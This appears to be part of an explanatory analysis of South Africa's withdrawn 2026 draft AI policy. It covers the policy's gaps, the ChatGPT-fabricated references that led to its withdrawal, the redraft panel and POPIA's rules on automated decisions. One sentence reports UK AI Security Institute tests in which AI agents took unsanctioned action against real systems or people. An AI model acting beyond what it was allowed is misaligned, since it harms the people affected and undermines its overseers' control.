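The draft policy would have given a rejected loan applicant far more protection than the 2024 framework did. If an automated system was involved, the bank would have had to tell her so, explain the result and let her challenge it. She could also have gone to the Ombudsperson and, where feasible, chosen to deal with a person instead. The draft proposed using section 71 of POPIA, which covers automated decisions, to support these protections.

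Even so, the bank could not have worked out from the draft exactly what it had to do. The draft did not specify whether "your score was too low" would be enough of an explanation, though it would not help the applicant correct an error or improve her chances. The draft also did not define what result would count as fair in a test for bias. A model can make mistakes equally often for two groups and still approve far fewer loans for one of them. The draft set no schedule for audits and no penalty for failing one.

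The 2026 draft policy recognised that some "highly capable AI foundation models" pose "unpredictable risks" and need different regulatory thresholds from other AI. This was an advance on the 2024 framework. But the passage appeared under research and innovation, did not suggest what the thresholds might measure, and left the matter to "further policy development".

They also suggested that any legislation should start with applications, where AI most affects people's safety and rights, before dealing with models and infrastructure. This makes sense for credit scoring, where the harm comes from a particular use, but it works less well for dangers in the model itself, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these capabilities come from training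 and carry over to every system built on the model. It also cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events where AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

The draft policy would not have required the foreign company to test for such capabilities before release, report serious incidents, or protect the model from theft. The Safety Institute could have written guidelines, but the drafters gave it no right to inspect models. They also did not explain how South Africa would enforce its standards on a company with no local office. They did raise the option of requiring a licence to deploy high-risk applications, which would have given the state some leverage over the company's South African customers.

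This gap would not have been unusual. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, and found that none outside the European Union places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. But the drafters used the EU's rules as their template, borrowing the risk levels for applications and leaving out the separate duties for general-purpose models.

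If the bank builds its credit-scoring system on the foreign model, it would have to explain and answer for a system whose inner workings it cannot see. ACT argued that small firms in this position should not bear duties they cannot fulfil, and that the companies supplying the underlying models should give them the information they need. ACT's members would benefit from lighter obligations, but its argument also applies to larger firms. The drafters did not divide responsibility between the bank and the model's supplier.

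### How firm the commitments were

The draft left much of the regulatory design undecided. Its implementation timetable referred to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks, but the text did not define the boundaries between these levels or list any banned uses. The draft described four approaches to regulation, which prioritised ethics, flexibility, economic growth and international alignment respectively, and concluded that a combination would be ideal. It later listed more "options", including broad principles, guardrails, a "Just AI" approach to reducing inequality, and legislation in some sectors.

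This was partly deliberate. Six months earlier Sondlo, the department official, had told Daily Maverick (2025), "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy", and described a range of governance options for each sector. By April 2026 the options included legislation, but the department had still not chosen among them.

Some of the text was contradictory. The drafters wanted organisations to collect as little personal data as possible, but also wanted a national effort to build large datasets for AI. Burger-Smidt criticised them for not explaining how to do both. In one sentence, the drafters went further and wrote that local personal data "must be treated as a public good" because of its value as market intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the strict enforcement of POPIA they promised elsewhere.

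TechCentral noted that the draft also gave no budget figures for any of the new bodies, despite the government's well-known difficulty in funding existing ones.

The draft's three-year timetable was already out of date when it was published. The department had planned to finalise the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks in 2025/26, but that financial year ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft appeared in the Gazette. In 2026/27 the government was to put rules for high-risk systems into effect while only beginning to design and fund the new institutions, so the rules could have taken effect before anyone was ready to enforce them. Full implementation was due in 2027/28. *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, predicted that the policy would be final only by the end of 2026/27, a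 year later than the department had planned.

In its explanatory note, the department defended the draft's "purposefully open-ended" wording. It argued that AI has too many uses for one national policy to cover, that the technology changes quickly, and that officials needed help from industry and specialists to find the right definitions. It called the draft "a work-in-progress" and "a point of departure". These are fair reasons to consult before deciding, say, how accurate a medical system must be, but weaker reasons for not choosing between approaches to regulation or settling which body would be in charge, since those are political decisions that outside experts cannot make for a government. The department had used a similar defence in 2024.

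### Reactions to the substance

Opinion was divided over whether the document was a policy. Rachel Adams (2026), in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, argued that it was, because a policy allocates authority and lays the basis for enforcement, whereas most African governments have published only strategies. She wrote that "much of this draft policy is very good", and praised its attention to human rights, inequality and redress. Adams was not a disinterested judge, since she works at the Global Center on AI Governance, whose experts helped shape the draft.

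In *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy*, the journalist Phillip de Wet (2026) argued that the government had "made not a single decision of consequence". De Wet compared the draft unfavourably with Zimbabwe's AI policy, which has measurable targets and deadlines. The criticism is fair for the draft's regulatory approach but too broad for the whole text. For example, requiring that people be told when a machine has made a decision about them is a real policy choice, even if it needs a law to take effect.

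DLA Piper's lawyers worried instead that the draft would disappoint South African AI developers because it focused mostly on governing AI and too little on building an AI industry. This seems harsh, given that the drafters proposed start-up accelerators, an innovation fund, tax breaks, shared supercomputers and easier access to government contracts. The lawyers raised stronger points about enforcement, asking when a human would have to intervene, whether companies could contract out of liability, and what penalties they would face for breaking the rules.

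The drafters took up several economic concerns that Timcke and colleagues had raised about the 2024 framework. They called for fair pay for South Africans who do AI work for foreign companies, internet access as a socio-economic right, and plans to reduce dependence on American and Chinese hardware. An opinion article in Business Report (2026) still called the policy's "underlying political economy" the central concern and expressed doubt that a new version would change it. McCrindle argued in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight* that AI should be governed in the public interest rather than left to corporate power.

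In June, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026), which had commented on the 2024 framework, called for a policy that clearly defines the responsibilities of government, universities, industry and civil society.

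## Why was the draft withdrawn, and what applies now?

On 25 April, two weeks after the 2026 draft policy came out, News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the policy's 67 references were made up, most likely by an AI tool.

One was an article on legal frameworks for AI, supposedly from a 2022 issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal exists, but its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, said it had published neither that article nor anything by an author with the surname Burman, the first author listed. The managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* also confirmed that a cited article on AI and social justice in South Africa did not exist. A third reference was to an "AI Policy Journal" that the reporters could not find. News24 could not establish the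 full number of false references, so six is a minimum, although Malatsi later said six was the maximum.

The department at first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the draft. But the next day Malatsi withdrew the draft in a statement on X, reproduced in Fasken (2026), calling the failure "not a mere technical issue". According to SAnews, he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks, and he promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

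The minister had disowned the draft in April, but its formal withdrawal took until June. On 5 June the government announced that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, said a rework would ensure that the policy "establishes national standards on the ethical use of AI", according to SAnews. A notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that day, as ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported. The original deadline for comments had passed two days earlier, so the draft had formally been open for comment for the full two months.

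### How the references passed review

Malatsi wrote to Parliament's communications committee on 28 April, asking to appear before it once an internal investigation was complete (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). ANC members of the committee demanded to know which officials had drafted and checked the document. The ANC and Malatsi's party, the Democratic Alliance, share power but are rivals, so some of the criticism was party politics.

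Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes two explanations the department offered at the hearing on 26 May. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, said two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. She also traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the false references had been carried over from the Chilean document into the policy, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still open.

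The Chilean explanation does not fit the references well. All five examples that News24 printed have South Africa or Africa in their titles, and a Chilean document would have had little reason to cite them. Perhaps a chatbot replaced Chilean sources with local-sounding ones during translation or editing. Either way, an AI tool probably did more writing than the word "editing" implies.

Malatsi told MPs that nobody had declared any use of AI or warned that some references were unverified. He accepted part of the blame, saying his office "did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that he told a technology conference in September that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate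 the Bibliography'* from his description of the lapse that month. The two statements are compatible, since the ministry seems to have argued over the proposals but trusted the sources without checking them.

The department placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which is not a finding of guilt. Jordan-Dyani expected disciplinary hearings to start within weeks and the process to end within 60 days, or by late July. No outcome had been widely reported by early December. MPs worried that the two were scapegoats, since the draft had passed through several stages of review and approval. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

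### Did the false references undermine the proposals?

A false reference does not make a proposal wrong. Several of the draft's main ideas came from identifiable sources, such as the European Union's AI Act and the Road Accident Fund, so anyone can judge them without the missing articles. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Malatsi made a similar point to MPs, saying that much of the draft's substance had not been widely contested before the scandal. This lack of dispute is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public had had only two weeks to read 86 pages.

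The invented articles were about regulation, legal frameworks, digital rights, ethics and social justice in African settings, where borrowed ideas most need local evidence. A European system of audits and certificates may not work with South African budgets and regulators, and research by local scholars on that question would have been worth citing. The false references made it look as if such research supported the draft. The damage was therefore greatest on the ethical and legal side of the policy, and the department was wrong to call it minor.

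Undisclosed use of ChatGPT also raised doubts about the text beyond the references. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University who helped News24 check the reference list, predicted that doubt would spread to "the credibility of the entire document". In August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that a new draft still had to win back public trust.

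Others saw a chance to fix weaknesses unrelated to the references. ASSAf called the withdrawal an important opportunity for more transparency, scientific rigour and expert oversight. Bhaso Ndzendze, a professor of politics at the University of Johannesburg, welcomed the review in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* (2026) but complained that the draft had ignored how AI is changing international higher education. Whitehead also saw the restart as an opportunity in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (1 December 2026).

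### Human checking inside government

The episode is more damaging as evidence about how government uses AI. Officials wrote the draft, managers reviewed it, the ministry commented on it and Cabinet cleared it for publication, but none of them opened the sources. The reporters found the problem by searching for the articles and asking the journals, which would take perhaps a day or two for 67 references.

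Malatsi said the lapse showed why "vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. It also showed that reviewers can approve work without checking it properly. The withdrawn draft relied heavily on people stepping in at set points, and they could approve decisions in the same way.

The department does not regard using AI as misconduct. It requires disclosure, verification and a person accountable for the content of each official document, and it has put a Responsible AI Use Policy in place for its staff, according to The Citizen. A disclosure requirement alone would not have helped here, because the officials did not disclose their use of AI. Malatsi told MPs that the department also needed internal checks for cases in which people, deliberately or not, fail to declare it. Requiring someone to find and open every source would have caught all five examples that News24 published.

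The new rules cover one department. In May the department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that could extend to other institutions.

### The panel and the redraft

In May, Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the policy:

- **Benjamin Rosman** (chair), an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand
- **Vukosi Marivate**, who heads an AI and data science institute at the University of Pretoria
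- **Alison Gillwald** of Research ICT Africa, the think tank that criticised the 2024 framework
- **Heather Irvine**, a technology lawyer at Bowmans
- **Tshepo Feela**, a member of the National Planning Commission
- **Jabu Mtsweni**, head of cybersecurity research at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- **Lufuno Tshikalange**, an advocate

Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) called the panel independent. Its members declared conflicts of interest and receive no pay, which supports that description. But the minister chose them, two of them serve on or work for state bodies, and the department supplies the "framing document" setting out the government's priorities for the review. The department also remains responsible for drafting the policy, while the panel can assess the withdrawn proposals, recommend changes,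 find real sources to replace the false ones and answer questions from the minister.

It can have the most influence at the end, when it must give an opinion on whether the new text accurately reflects its recommendations and whether serious concerns remain. If the government publishes that opinion, the public will be able to see where officials overruled the experts, but the mandate that Mzekandaba reported does not require the government to publish it.

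MPs asked how Malatsi had selected the panel, what it would cost, and why the department had not held a broader meeting of interested groups instead. Malatsi answered that the members covered academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity, that the department would pay only for logistics, and that it would still consult others. Asked whether bringing in outsiders meant that the state could not lead such work itself, he replied that "the truth of the matter is we don't" have the capability.

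The timetable has slipped since then.

| Step | Plan in May 2026 | Plan by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | August to September 2026 | Deadline of 30 November 2026 |
| Cabinet | November to December 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment | January 2027 | After Cabinet approves the text |
| Final policy | By the end of March 2027 | No realistic chance of meeting that date |

The last entry follows from the others. If Cabinet releases the redraft in March and the public again gets two months to comment, the department could not start revising it before about June. The revised draft would then need to return to Cabinet, so adoption before the second half of 2027 looks unlikely.

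van Rooyen reported the 30 November deadline. By early December there was no public word on whether the drafting team had met it. In mid-November Malatsi was in Silicon Valley with President Ramaphosa's delegation while the redraft was still under way, according to Patel (2026), in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*. A week later his officials told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, as TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported.

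Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the redrafted text will stay confidential until Cabinet approves it for comment. Little is therefore known publicly about how it will treat safety. Ntshavheni's promise of national standards on ethical use suggests that ethics will remain prominent, but it does not indicate how the policy will handle the testing of powerful models or the proposed National AI Safety Institute. Sangoni-Diko, whose committee has been considering a separate AI Act, argued in July that governance is a strategic advantage rather than a brake on innovation, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*. Parliament may therefore be a more likely source of binding rules than the policy.

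### Automated decisions under POPIA

The withdrawal did not remove anyone's legal rights, because the draft had never been binding. DLA Piper noted that the policy was meant to give effect to laws that already existed, and those laws still apply. The most directly relevant is section 71 of POPIA, which restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person. It works in steps:

1. **Effect.** The decision must have legal consequences for the person or affect them substantially.
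2. **Automation.** It must rest solely on automated processing of personal information.
3. **Profiling.** The processing must be intended to build a profile of the person, such as their creditworthiness, health, reliability, conduct or performance at work.
4. **Ban.** If all three conditions hold, the organisation may not subject the person to the decision unless an exception applies.
5. **Exceptions.** One covers decisions connected with making or carrying out a contract, provided that the person got what they asked for or the organisation took appropriate measures to protect their interests. The other covers decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies such measures.
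6. **Safeguards.** Under the contract exception, appropriate measures must let the person make representations about the decision and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so.

If a bank's automated credit scoring system rejects a loan applicant, she has not received what she asked for, so the bank must explain enough of the logic for her to challenge the result. The bank does not have to change its decision, and the section does not expressly entitle her to a decision by a person, whereas the European Union's data protection law does in comparable cases. If the system grants the loan at a high interest rate, the bank could argue that it met her request and owes her no safeguards.

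The word "solely" is the section's biggest weakness. A bank that has an employee confirm each refusal can argue that the decision was not fully automated, and the section sets no minimum for what that employee must do. This gap matters because human review can fail, as it did with the draft policy itself.

POPIA's other rules cover more uses of AI. An organisation must have a lawful basis for processing personal information, collect no more than it needs, keep it secure and report breaches. These duties can apply when a company trains a model on customer records or an official pastes a citizen's file into a chatbot. They can also apply to a foreign company that processes personal information using equipment or other means in South Africa.

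A person who thinks an organisation has broken the law can complain to the Information Regulator, which can investigate and issue an enforcement notice. Ignoring the notice is an offence, and the Regulator can fine the organisation up to R10 million for it. Breaking section 71 is not an offence in itself, so an organisation usually gets a chance to correct its conduct before it faces a fine. In July 2023 the Regulator fined the justice department R5 million for failing to comply with a notice that followed a cyberattack. Victims can also sue for damages without proving that the organisation was negligent.

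### Other laws, and what they miss

Several older laws apply to AI without mentioning it. The National Credit Act, the most specific of these for lenders, bars credit-scoring models that discriminate unfairly and entitles rejected applicants to the main reason in writing if they ask. A joint standard on cybersecurity has also bound banks and insurers since June 2025, and it covers their AI systems along with the rest of their technology.

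| Harm | Existing protection | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by an AI system | Equality and employment equity laws | No general duty to test for bias before use |
| An unfair decision by a state body | The right to written reasons and review by a court | No general duty to reveal that AI was involved |
| Misuse of personal data | POPIA | Harm from data that do not identify anyone |
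| Fake intimate images | The Cybercrimes Act, which covers simulated images | Many other kinds of deepfake, unless they amount to fraud, defamation or another wrong |
| Injury or damage from a defective product | The Consumer Protection Act, which counts software as goods | Purely financial loss; its application to online AI services is uncertain |
| Dangerous abilities in a foundation model | Criminal law, once somebody misuses the model | No duty to test the model or report serious incidents |

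Most of these protections depend on the victim taking action. A job applicant has to suspect that software rejected her unfairly, gather some evidence and find the time and money to complain, but under current law she may never learn that an AI system processed her application. The withdrawn draft would have eased that burden with audits and notices to the people affected.

Complaints after harm has occurred are a poor substitute for testing foundation models before release. A company does not have to show any South African authority what a model can do before offering it to South Africans, even if the model helps users carry out cyberattacks. The police can pursue an attacker they identify, but no regulator has a specific power to order the company to fix or withdraw the model because it can assist cyberattacks.
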